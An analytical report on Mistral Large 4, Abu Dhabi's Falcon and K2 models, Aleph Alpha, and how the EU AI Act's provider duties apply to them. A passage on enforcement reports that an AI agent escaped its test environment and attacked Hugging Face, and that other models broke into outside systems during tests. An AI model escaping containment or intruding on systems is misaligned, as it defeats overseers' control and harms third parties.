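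Lample says most Chinese laboratories use two to three times as many chips as Mistral. Pierre Stock, the vice-president for science, says the company has proprietary techniques that let it reach equal or better capability with much less compute. They attribute the gain mainly to reinforcement learning. Mistral built a system that generates hundreds of thousands of sandboxes, sealed-off computing environments where the model can practise mathematics, programming or searching for security flaws. The company also says it relied much less on distillation than its competitors did.

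Outsiders can't check the claim about distillation. The claim about efficiency is plausible but unproven, because Large 4 used less compute than the best Chinese open models but also scores lower. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro has nearly the same total size and fewer active parameters, and it was eight points ahead of the Large 4 preview on version 4 of the Artificial Analysis index. A fair test would need the training compute of both models, and Mistral's can only be estimated.

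Mistral released the preview while still training the model, and expected the final version to do better on benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* gives the final model a headline score of 26 on version 5, only one point more than the preview's 25. But the average time per task fell from about 40 minutes to 20, which probably matters more to many customers.

#### Price and licence

Mistral Large 4 is cheap per token. Mistral launched it at about $1.36 per million input tokens and $4.18 per million output tokens, and halved those prices for the first two weeks. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* now lists $0.70 and $2.10, so the company seems to have kept the discount. With three input tokens for each output token, the average price is $1.05 per million tokens, compared with $2.15 for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and $20 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

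Large 4 is less cheap per finished task because it produces so much output. The preview used 200 million output tokens to complete the Artificial Analysis tests, while the median model used 81 million. Even at the discounted price, it cost $0.57 per task, compared with $0.13 for MiMo-V2.6-Pro. OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna matched Large 4's score at $0.07 per task. The final version is faster, so it may also use fewer tokens. On these figures, though, a customer who cares only about price and general ability would not choose Mistral.

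Large 4's licence is more restrictive than the Apache 2.0 terms of Large 3. Mistral calls it the Ecosystem Open-Weight License and bases it on the MIT licence. Companies may modify the model and use it commercially, but anyone offering it to others as a service needs a separate agreement with Mistral. Moonshot's terms for Kimi K3.1 Pro are similar but exempt smaller hosts. Mistral had already used a modified MIT licence for *Mistral Medium 3.5* (2026), which Large 4 replaces.

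### Large 4 on independent tests

The table compares the preview with two OpenAI models and three Chinese open-weight ones. The figures come from Journal du Net's *Code, finance, français, cybersécurité... On a testé Mistral Large 4*.

| Test | Mistral Large 4 preview | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, version 4.3.2 | 38.4 | 52.7 | 38.1 | 44.8 | 43.6 | 39.5 |
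| DeepSWE (software projects) | 61.7% | 74.1% | 66% | 69% | 69% | 74.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work on a command line) | 22.7% | 59.6% | 13.6% | 38.9% | 17.2% | 19.7% |
| Finance Agent v2 | 54.7% | 53.5% | 49% | 55.8% | 53.1% | 53.5% |
| Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark | 15.8% | 5.4% | 2.9% | 8.3% | 12.9% | 6.7% |

Large 4 is weakest at programming, where it has the lowest DeepSWE score of the six models. On finance, all the models except Luna score within about two and a half percentage points of one another. Large 4's legal result looks better, at nearly three times GPT-6 Astra's score, but it still fails about five of every six tasks. Journal du Net also ran four small tests comparing Large 4 with Luna and GLM-5.3. It liked Large 4's French and security work, but found it behind on code and on analysing a financial document.

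On version 5 of the index, which is harder, the final model scored 26 points, compared with 32 for two Chinese open-weight models and 25 for Meta's Muse Spark Open. By early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47 points and Claude Fable 5.2 had 65. Mistral correctly describes Large 4 as the highest-scoring Western open-weight model on the index, though it leads Meta's model by only one point. Its gain over Mistral's own Medium 3.5, from April, is larger, since that model scored only 5 points on the same version.

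Mistral claims to lead the world in cybersecurity. Large 4 had the highest score of any model on CyberGym-E2E, one of three tests in Artificial Analysis' security index, solving 82% of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored zero and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1%, but only because they refused the tasks. On another of the three tests, Astra solved 37% and Large 4 solved 16%. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said that Large 4 was ahead of the Chinese models in certain respects, "including cyber". It beat the Chinese model MiMo-V2.6-Pro by three points on CyberGym-E2E, but MiMo led the overall security index by 56 points to 50.

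A model that helps a company find security holes in its own network can still be more useful to it than a stronger model that refuses. Lample says customers had complained about such refusals from closed models.

### How many months behind

In a French debate on AI on 4 December 2026, Marine Le Pen, who leads the National Rally's members of parliament, said that Mistral was six to eight months behind the American companies. Rozier (2026) checked the claim for the technology site Frandroid in *Mistral AI face à OpenAI, Google et Anthropic*. Frandroid keeps its own combined score for AI models, with records since January 2025. According to HeadTopics' *Classement IA*, the score draws on test results from Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis.

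Rozier used those records to calculate a backward-looking lag for Large 4, which has 85.0 points. Claude Opus 4.6 reached that score on 5 February 2026, and GPT-5.2 had come close, with nearly 84, in December 2025. HeadTopics' *Mistral AI* gives the lag as 8 to 10.5 months, depending on which model is the starting point. The shorter figure matches the time between Opus 4.6 and the Large 4 preview, and the longer one fits the time between GPT-5.2 and the release of Large 4's weights.

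Those figures describe Mistral's position when Large 4 came out. By 5 December the lag was ten months, counting from Opus 4.6.

Both numbers carry some error. Frandroid gives a leading model, Gemini 4 Neon, a range of 101.5 to 105.4 points, or about two points either way. The American record rose by roughly 19 points in the ten months after Opus 4.6, so two points equal about a month of progress. It is therefore reasonable to count GPT-5.2, which was only about a point short. The score is much less dependable for models with few published results. For example, Tower-Plus 72B, from the Portuguese company Unbabel, has a provisional score of 88.0, which would put it above Large 4.

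Mensch gives a vaguer estimate, putting his company, Mistral, "a few months" behind OpenAI or Anthropic, and Willison has suggested perhaps six. Neither estimate is absurd, since Rozier found a gap of 6 to 11 months depending on the measure, but six to eight months is the end of that range most favorable to Mistral.

The comparison with China is at least as important for Mistral, because Chinese developers also offer customers models they can download. Of the 13 open-weight models ahead of Large 4 in Frandroid's ranking, 11 are Chinese. Moonshot's Kimi K3 passed 85 points in mid-July, less than three months before the Large 4 preview. Mistral was therefore much closer to the Chinese open models than to the American closed ones when Large 4 launched, though Moonshot has since released a stronger model.

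Mistral has roughly kept pace with the American frontier over the past year but has not closed the gap. It gained about 20 points in the 11 months between Large 3 and Large 4, or 1.8 a month, while the American record rose by about 1.9 a month over most of the same period. Large 3 must have had about 65 points when GPT-5.2 had nearly 84, a gap of some 19 points, and in December 2026 the gap is 18.8. Keeping pace while American spending on compute rose steeply is better than Mistral's resources would suggest.

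American companies broke the record nine times in 2026, while Mistral released one large model. Its next large model, Large 5, is reportedly already in pretraining. Frandroid calculates that Large 5 would need about 100 points in March 2027, or 104 in June, to be six months behind the leaders. The June figure requires little forecasting, since the best American models already have about 104. Mistral would have to gain 19 points in eight months, compared with the 20 it gained in the previous 11. The new chips give it a reasonable chance.

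### Falcon's large models of 2023

TII belongs to a research council of the Abu Dhabi government, so it does not have to earn back what a model costs. In 2024 the council committed $300 million to a foundation that promotes open release of the Falcon models. TII built the early Falcon models with researchers from LightOn, a small company in Paris.

Their most lasting contribution was the training data. Most developers in 2023 believed that web pages alone were too messy to train a good model, so they added curated books, scientific papers and online discussions. In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) set out to show that well-filtered web text was enough. They started with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and removed pages from blocklisted addresses. They then extracted the main text of each page, sorted the pages by language, and discarded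 those that looked repetitive or machine-generated.

Next they removed duplicates, which waste compute and encourage a model to memorise. Comparing every page with every other would take far too long, so they used a method called MinHash. It treats each page as a set of short word sequences and measures the similarity of two pages, A and B, as

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the number of sequences the pages share divided by the number that occur in either. A hash function turns every sequence into an effectively random number, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each page. The chance that two pages have the same smallest number is exactly J. Repeating this with many hash functions gives a short fingerprint for each page, and pages with closely matching fingerprints are near-copies. A further pass deleted long passages that appeared word for word elsewhere.

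The whole process removed nearly 90% of the original documents and left about five trillion tokens, of which TII published 600 billion. Small models trained only on RefinedWeb did better than models of the same size trained on The Pile, a well-known curated collection. This result is consistent with later experiments by Patel and Han, in which better data saved more compute than better model designs.

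The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) trained Falcon 40B on a trillion tokens and released it in May 2023. The model topped Hugging Face's ranking of open models. TII first asked commercial users for royalties, then switched to the Apache 2.0 licence within days. In September it released Falcon 180B, which it had trained on 3.5 trillion tokens with up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 chips. Falcon 180B took first place among open pretrained models on the same ranking, with an average score of 68.7 against 67.4 for Llama 2 70B. Hugging Face placed it somewhere between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, depending on the test.

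By the 6ND rule, Falcon 180B took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and Llama 2 70B about 8.4 × 10²³, so TII used four and a half times as much compute as Meta to gain only 1.3 points. Falcon 180B also took a lot of compute to run, since it used all 180 billion parameters for every token. Three months later, Mixtral beat Llama 2 70B on most tests with 13 billion active parameters, which left little reason to use Falcon 180B.

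TII's compute was substantial for the time. Alibaba used only about a quarter more, 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, to train Qwen3-235B in 2025, and that model was far more capable. TII did not have the improvements in data, design and reinforcement learning made over the following year and a half. To remain competitive, it would have had to keep paying for runs of this size and for the experiments behind them. It also lost several of the researchers behind Falcon, who left to found a company, Adaptive ML, and Guilherme Penedo, who went to Hugging Face and worked on an even larger set of filtered web text.

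### The turn to small models

The next Falcon models were much smaller. Falcon 2, released in May 2024, had 11 billion parameters, and the largest Falcon 3 model, released that December, had 10 billion. TII presented them as able to run on a single chip or even a laptop. Falcon-H1, a family released in May 2025, ranged from half a billion to 34 billion parameters and introduced the design that TII has used for its best-known models since.

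That design addresses the memory problem that Mistral 7B had avoided by limiting how far back its layers could attend. An ordinary attention layer stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each token it processes. A model with the dimensions of Mistral 7B but no such limit would store about 131 kilobytes per token. A text of 100,000 tokens would take 13 gigabytes, nearly as much as the model's weights.

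A state-space layer keeps a summary of fixed size instead. For each new token x it updates the summary h and produces an output y:

h(t) = A(t) h(t−1) + B(t) x(t)

y(t) = C(t) h(t)

A determines how much of the old summary to keep, B how much of the new token to add, and C what to read out. In Mamba-2, the version Falcon-H1 uses, these values depend on the token, so the layer can learn to keep a name and forget a filler word. The summary takes the same space after a million tokens as after ten. It can't hold everything, so the layer is poor at recalling an exact detail from far back in the text, such as a telephone number, which attention does well.

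Falcon-H1 runs attention and state-space components side by side in each layer and combines their outputs. Zuo, Velikanov and colleagues (2025), in *Falcon-H1*, gave the state-space part twice as much capacity as attention. They report that the 34-billion-parameter version generates very long texts up to eight times as fast as Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. The advantage is small or absent with short texts because the model has much less stored data to reduce.

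#### The January 2026 results

Falcon-H1R 7B is a reasoning model built on this design. TII first trained it on long worked solutions, then used reinforcement learning. TII reported a score of 88.1% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, ahead of a 15-billion-parameter model from the American company ServiceNow. DeepSeek's much larger R1 had scored 79.8% on the same competition a year earlier.

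The result is impressive for a model that fits on a good laptop, but competition problems are short and have answers that a program can check, so they are ideal for this kind of training. On version 4 of the broader Artificial Analysis index, Falcon-H1R scored 16 when the leading models scored about 50. That was respectable for its size, though a slightly larger Alibaba model did better.

TII released Falcon-H1 Arabic in January 2026 in versions with 3, 7 and 34 billion parameters. By TII's figures, they averaged about 62%, 71% and 75% on the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard, a public collection of tests in Arabic. The largest beat Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, which have about twice as many parameters. This shows that specialised training can make up for size, but both rivals were older models, so it doesn't show that Falcon was better at Arabic than the best closed models of the time.

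Arabic is a sensible specialty for TII. Most written Arabic is in the standard language, but people speak dialects that differ greatly from it and from one another, and there is relatively little text in these dialects to train on. Falcon-Emirati, the October 2026 model, narrows this specialty to the Emirati dialect. A state institute can justify such work even if few customers would pay for it.

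### The other Emirati models

Abu Dhabi's second line of models, which includes K2 Horizon, is now the stronger one. Its developer, the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), belongs to the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which is also a state body. In September 2025, IFM and the Abu Dhabi technology company G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. The developers said it matched far larger models at mathematics. K2 Think is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2.

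Researchers at ETH Zurich disputed this within days, in *Debunking the Claims of K2-Think*. They found that about half the problems in one of the hardest mathematics tests were also in the model's training data. The developers had also let K2 Think produce three answers and used another model to choose the best, while its competitors had one attempt each. In the researchers' fairer comparison, K2 Think did worse than other open models of similar size.

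The first K2 Think also depended on China, since IFM built it on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. The second version, released in January 2026, has 70 billion parameters and uses a base model that IFM trained itself. IFM publishes the base model's weights, training data and code, so the model is much closer to open source in the strict sense than Mistral's or DeepSeek's models.

Lack of money therefore probably doesn't explain Falcon's small size. Abu Dhabi is paying for a larger general model at another institute and building data centres for American companies. It seems to have divided the work, or at least to have stopped relying on TII for its strongest general model.

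### Why Aleph Alpha left the contest

Germany once had a contender too in Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg company that trained its own Luminous models. In November 2023 it announced more than $500 million in funding from backers that included Bosch and the retail group Schwarz, though much of it was research money rather than ordinary investment. Less than a year later its founder, Jonas Andrulis, told Bloomberg that having a European language model was not enough of a business. The company turned to software that helps governments and companies use AI models, including those from other developers.

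The cost of keeping up rose every year, while customers could download Llama or Mixtral for free. Aleph Alpha was selling to the same cautious European buyers as Mistral, so an appeal to sovereignty was evidently not enough without a competitive model. Mistral had one in 2023 and could raise much more money because of it. A government funds TII, so it has never faced this problem.

### What Mistral and Falcon can each claim

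Neither Mistral nor TII, which develops Falcon, is at the frontier. Mistral Large 4 is ten months behind the frontier on a broad capability score, and it ranks first only on tests where the leading models refuse the tasks or every model does badly. TII chooses to build small models that do not compete on general capability.

Mistral's lead is more secure in Europe than in the wider group Artificial Analysis describes as "outside the US and China". No other European developer has an open general model of similar strength, and the nearest rival elsewhere is probably IFM. TII can claim a lead only in Arabic, and mainly among downloadable models. To claim more, it would need to show results against current closed models.

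A bank that wants a model on its own servers for legal or security work can reasonably shortlist Mistral Large 4, though it should run the Chinese models on the same tasks first. Mistral seems to accept that some customers will prefer the Chinese models, since its *Models Overview* lists models from Z.ai and DeepSeek beside its own. Falcon suits a phone, a laptop or a government office that needs good Arabic without a data centre. Google and Alibaba could easily enter that market, since they are much larger, also publish small models and have more data to train them on.

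Mistral's strongest claim is that it is independent, but this is only partly true. Stock argues that nobody can cut off a model once copies of its weights are all over the internet, and he is right about Large 4 as it exists today. But Mistral needs thousands of new American chips to train each new generation. TII and IFM also depend on American chips, and the United States requires licences to export advanced chips to the Emirates. An American order could prevent all three developers from building competitive new models, though they would keep the ones they already have.

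## What the EU AI Act requires of model developers and whom it favours

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company has its headquarters. A developer's duties depend mostly on how much compute it used to train the model. The Act therefore favours developers of small models, which include most European developers. Mistral is the main exception, because it probably used enough compute to train its new flagship that it has the same safety duties as the developers of the best American models.

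### Duties that apply to every provider

The Act holds the provider responsible, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and offers it under their own name. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a language model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens, so a model with 7 billion parameters passes that level after 2.4 trillion tokens. The Act therefore covers even fairly small models.

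A provider must write technical documentation covering the model's design, training process, data, compute, energy use and test results, and keep it up to date. It must give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Without being asked, it must also give companies that build products on the model a separate set of documents explaining what the model can and can't do and how to integrate it. The European Commission's *Article 53* protects the provider's trade secrets in this second set.

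The provider also needs a copyright policy. EU law generally lets companies copy works for data mining if they have lawful access to them, unless the owner has reserved that right. The policy must set out how the provider finds and respects these reservations. The law firm Steptoe (2024) points out that this duty applies wherever the training took place, so an American or Chinese developer can't avoid it by training at home.

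Providers must also publish a summary of the training data, using a template from the AI Office. According to Slaughter and May, the summary must appear on the provider's website and on every public channel where it distributes the model, no later than when the model enters the EU market. Finally, a provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before offering its model there, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. Mistral doesn't need a representative, but this is a small advantage because other providers can hire a law firm to act as one.

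These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of older models, such as DeepSeek's R1 and Falcon 180B, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### Extra duties above 10²⁵ FLOP

The Act classifies a model as carrying systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes a model has such capabilities once its cumulative training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that level if it finds equivalent capabilities or impact.

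A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after its model reaches the threshold or it learns that the model will. It can argue in the notification that the model is not among the most advanced. The extra duties apply from the moment the model reaches the threshold. If the Commission accepts the argument, they end on the date of its decision.

Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* reproduces the extra duties. The provider must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously. It must also assess and reduce EU-wide risks. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the main ones, which include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model. The provider must report serious incidents without undue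 delay and protect the model and its data centres from attack, although much of that protection serves no purpose once the developer publishes the model's weights.

Compute is easy to define but is a rough guide to capability. The table uses C ≈ 6ND to estimate how many training tokens each model would need to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. The parameter counts and scores come from Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*.

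| Model | Active parameters | Tokens needed to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Artificial Analysis index, version 4.3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 16 trillion | 44 |
| Mistral Large 4 preview | 49 to 52 billion | 32 to 34 trillion | 38 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 42 billion | 40 trillion | 46 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 billion | 42 trillion | 45 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18 billion | 93 trillion | 42 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 16 billion | 104 trillion | 39 |

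Alibaba trained Qwen3-235B on 36 trillion tokens in 2025. If the other developers used roughly that amount, Kimi K3 is far above the threshold, the next three models are close to it, and the two Flash models are far below it. Yet GLM-5.3-Flash scored four points higher than Mistral's model. The presumption could therefore apply to Mistral's model but not to a stronger Chinese one, although the Commission could still designate the latter. Reinforcement learning adds compute that pretraining token counts leave out, so some of these models may be closer to the threshold than they appear in the table.

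A summary attached to an article by Zhang (2026) on the Chinese site Huxiu gives 70 billion parameters as the threshold for Chinese frontier models. The Act contains no such threshold. Falcon 180B had far more than 70 billion parameters but took only about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

### Whether Mistral Large 4 crosses the threshold

Mistral has not published the training compute of Large 4. If its 3,800 chips averaged 40% of full speed for 60 days, the total was about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the 10²⁵ threshold. The total would fall below the threshold only if the chips averaged about 20% of full speed or less, or if training took about half as long. The estimate assumes 16-bit arithmetic, and the total could be higher if Mistral used faster 8-bit arithmetic for part of the run.

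The number of tokens is a less reassuring check. With 52 billion active parameters, 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would correspond to about 63 trillion tokens, a very large amount of text. Pretraining alone would take 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP with Alibaba's 36 trillion tokens, just over the Act's threshold of 10²⁵, and 0.8 × 10²⁵ with 25 trillion, just under it.

Post-training also counts towards the total, however, and Mistral relied heavily on reinforcement learning. Large 4 therefore probably crosses the threshold, though the public figures don't prove it.

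News.at found that Mistral's documents do not state how the company classifies the model. Mistral may have notified the Commission privately. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, and an entry there would confirm the model's classification.

Mistral would also have a reasonable case for asking the Commission to lift the classification. Large 4 scored 26 on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index when the best American model had 65, so its general ability is well below that of the most advanced models. But it was close to the leaders in cybersecurity and its weights are public, which makes the case harder to argue.

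### The relief for open-source models

The Act exempts some open-source providers from writing technical documentation, providing documentation to companies that build on the model, and appointing an EU representative. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. None of these exemptions apply if the model carries systemic risk.

To qualify for the Act's open-source exemptions, a provider must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use. The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model free of charge. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences meet these conditions. The Commission's 2025 guidelines rule out licences that restrict a model to research, set limits based on the number of users, or require a separate commercial licence for certain uses.

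Kimi K3.1 Pro and Meta's Llama models fail this test because their licences restrict large companies. Mistral Large 4 also fails, because hosting it for others requires a separate licence from Mistral. Mistral therefore has to write the full documentation for its flagship even if the model is below 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash seems to qualify, since it has an MIT licence and is probably well below the threshold. At present the relief probably helps a Chinese developer's main model more than Mistral's.

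Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025 under an Apache 2.0 licence, would qualify for the Act's open-source relief if its training stayed below 10²⁵ FLOP. The relief does not require providers to publish their training data, though the Open Source Initiative's stricter definition comes closer to requiring it. The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* (2026) records no information about the model's pretraining or later training data. The index measures openness, not legal compliance, so its entry doesn't show that Mistral failed to publish the training-data summary the Act requires. Mistral also scored zero in Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* on a question about the largest sources of user data in its training.

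### When a company that adapts or hosts a model becomes its provider

Most companies that download a model and train it further do not become providers. The Commission treats them as providers only if the further training uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. Even then, they have to document only their own changes and the new training data.

Developers often keep their compute secret, so the guidelines also give fixed limits for cases where the original model's compute is unavailable. According to Mondaq, the limit is then one third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model carries systemic risk and one third of 10²³ FLOP if it doesn't. On H100 chips running at 40% of full speed, reaching the first limit takes about 2.3 million chip-hours. Reaching the second takes about 23,000, which a medium-sized company can easily afford.

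Epoch AI estimates that Qwen3-235B took 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so a company could use another 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train it further before becoming a provider. If the company had no usable figure for the original, the lower limit would apply, and it could use only 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, about a fiftieth as much.

Cursor has probably exceeded the limit. Lee Robinson, who works there, said in March 2026 that only about a quarter of the compute behind its Composer 2 model came from the Chinese base model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. By that estimate, Cursor's own training used about three times as much compute as Moonshot's, or nine times the limit. In the EU, Cursor would be the provider of Composer 2.

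A cloud company does not become a model's provider just by hosting it. If it serves an unchanged Kimi model under Moonshot's name, the provider's duties stay with Moonshot, because Moonshot developed the model and put it on the market by offering the download. This rule helps Chinese developers reach European customers through European hosts.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

The Act states developers' duties in general terms. A voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, sets out specific measures for meeting them. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

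A provider can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code. The Commission focuses on checking that signatories keep to the Code, according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). A provider that doesn't sign must show that its own methods are adequate. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

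Kroet (2025) reported that some 26 companies had signed the code of practice by 1 August 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 in September 2026, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The Commission's April list had 28 names. By September, eight small organisations were no longer listed and one new name had been added. None of the eight was a well-known model developer, so the shorter list doesn't mean that the main companies are leaving.

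xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign at all on 18 July 2025, according to UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*. The company argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act itself.

The September list includes no Chinese developer and neither of Abu Dhabi's two institutes. No reasons are listed. A Chinese company might want to avoid promising a foreign authority access to its safety work, or might see little benefit when Europeans can download its models anyway.

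News reports sometimes confuse this Code with a second Code, on labelling AI-generated content. About 190 organisations, including Meta, have signed the second, but again no Chinese model developer has, according to Zhang. The only Chinese signatory she names is the computer maker Lenovo.

### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office could do little more than talk to providers. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand documents, test models itself, order corrections and restrict a model's availability in the EU. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

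The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably right, because his firm represents providers in the EU and deals with the AI Office on their behalf. 29 August fell on the weekend when Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, wrote about the requests on LinkedIn.

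The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had sent requests for information to more than 30 companies, Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* reports. Virkkunen later said that about ten developers of the most advanced models received questions on safety, and about 20 companies received questions on copyright and training data. The second group had not published detailed summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. This at least shows that Chinese developers have not avoided the Commission's scrutiny by staying out of the Code.

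The safety questions followed serious incidents in July. An agent running on OpenAI models had escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, and three of Anthropic's models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, who told reporters on 11 September that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". A recall would work well against a closed model but would do little about weights that people have already downloaded.

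The Commission is also building its own secure environments for testing advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), and the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support this work. The office may lack the staff to test many models, since 40 of its 140 employees were working on AI safety when Agence Europe reported earlier in the year.

The office can also get outside information through three channels it opened in August, which Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes. One lets insiders report a provider anonymously, and another lets companies that build on a model complain about its developer. The third, a general complaints form, doesn't cover the duties of model providers, so an author can't use it to report a developer suspected of ignoring a copyright reservation.

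Edwin Weijdema, an executive at the software company Veeam, expects the first year to bring more orders to correct problems than large fines. That seems likely, since the Commission has to gather evidence, starting with information requests, before it can punish anyone.

#### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since late July 2026, did little for model developers. It left Article 53 unchanged and did not delay its duties. It mainly helped companies that use AI in sensitive areas such as hiring, by postponing the rules for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. From 2 December 2026, it also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

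The AI Office now also oversees products that a developer builds on its own model, such as a chatbot, a task that national authorities might otherwise have divided. Having one supervisor instead of up to 27 should simplify compliance for any company that sells across the EU. The European Commission also proposed extending simplified documentation rules from small companies to somewhat larger ones, about 8,250 in all.

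### Licences that exclude European users

Some developers avoid European obligations by not licensing their models in Europe. Tencent, the Chinese internet company, published the weights of Hunyuan-Large in November 2024 under a licence that did not apply in the EU. Its licences for several later Hunyuan models also exclude the United Kingdom and South Korea.

When Meta released Llama 3.2 in September 2024, it did not license the models that could read images to individuals living in the EU or companies based there. Europeans could still use products that other companies had built on these models, and could download the text-only versions. The Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, could all read images, so the restriction covered the whole family.

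The AI Act seems a poor explanation for Meta's choice, because its duties apply to text models too. Two months before Llama 3.2, Meta had released Llama 3.1 405B in Europe, although training it took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the threshold. Data protection law is a better explanation. In June 2024 Meta had paused plans to train on Europeans' public posts at the Irish regulator's request, and in July it blamed Europe's unpredictable regulation when it announced that it would hold back its image-reading models. Tencent gives no reason in its licences, but they exclude the United Kingdom, which has a data protection law much like the EU's and no equivalent of the AI Act, so the Act is probably not the whole explanation for Tencent's exclusions either.

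Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly bars its model from the EU market and another company builds it into a product sold there anyway, the second company becomes the model's provider and takes on the provider's duties under the Act. A European start-up that ignored the EU exclusion in Tencent's licence would break the licence and also have to document a model it didn't train.

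Developers have also launched some products later in the EU than elsewhere. Google opened its Bard chatbot in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but in the EU only in July, after the Irish data protection regulator raised questions. Meta's assistant reached the EU in March 2025, about a year and a half after its American launch. Both cases predate August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for models began to apply, so they are evidence about European regulation in general. There is less evidence about launches since then. In September 2026 the Commission declined to tell reporters which versions of the leading models were available in the EU.

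### Whether the Act favours European developers

The compute threshold is the strongest evidence that the Act helps European developers. Most of them, including Aleph Alpha and Pleias, train models with far less than 10²⁵ FLOP, if they train large models at all, so they have no systemic-risk duties. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the largest Chinese developers do. But small American and Chinese developers get the same treatment as small European ones, so the threshold favours Europe only because Europe has little compute.

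Restrictive licences may help Mistral in particular. A German company that wants to run a Western open-weight model on its own servers can't license Llama 4, so Mistral faces less competition. The benefit is modest, since Llama 4 was never a leading model and many Chinese models remain available. Mistral can also tell cautious customers that it signed the whole Code. This distinguishes it from Meta and every Chinese developer, but not from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which signed too.

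Virkkunen would like the outcome to favour Europe, and has called for faster development of European models so that the EU does not depend on American and Chinese ones. This gives foreign companies reason to worry about how the Commission will use its discretion, but the information requests so far give little support for that worry, because the Commission asked the companies with the most advanced models about safety and the companies without data summaries about data.

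European developers have mostly treated the Act as a burden. In late 2023 Mistral and Aleph Alpha lobbied against binding rules for general-purpose models, and the French, German and Italian governments pushed for self-regulation instead. In July 2025 more than 40 European chief executives, including Mistral's Arthur Mensch, asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years. Companies often oppose regulation that would cost them little, so this opposition is weak evidence about the size of the burden, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the Act favours Mistral.

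The cost of compliance is largely fixed, so it is a heavier burden for a company with less income. Nobody has published what the safety duties cost Mistral. If they cost €10 million a year, that would be more than 1% of its revenue for 2026, but only about 0.03% of what Anthropic now spends on compute and infrastructure in a year. Fines can also take a larger share of a smaller company's turnover, since the €15 million maximum is more than 3% of turnover for any company with turnover below €500 million.

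Tencent can also exclude the EU from a licence and still have the Chinese market, while Mistral can't reasonably abandon its home market. But Mistral would need to do much of the same testing anyway to sell security software to banks and governments. It trialled Large 4 with selected partners and state authorities before publishing the weights, and customers in those fields would probably expect at least that.

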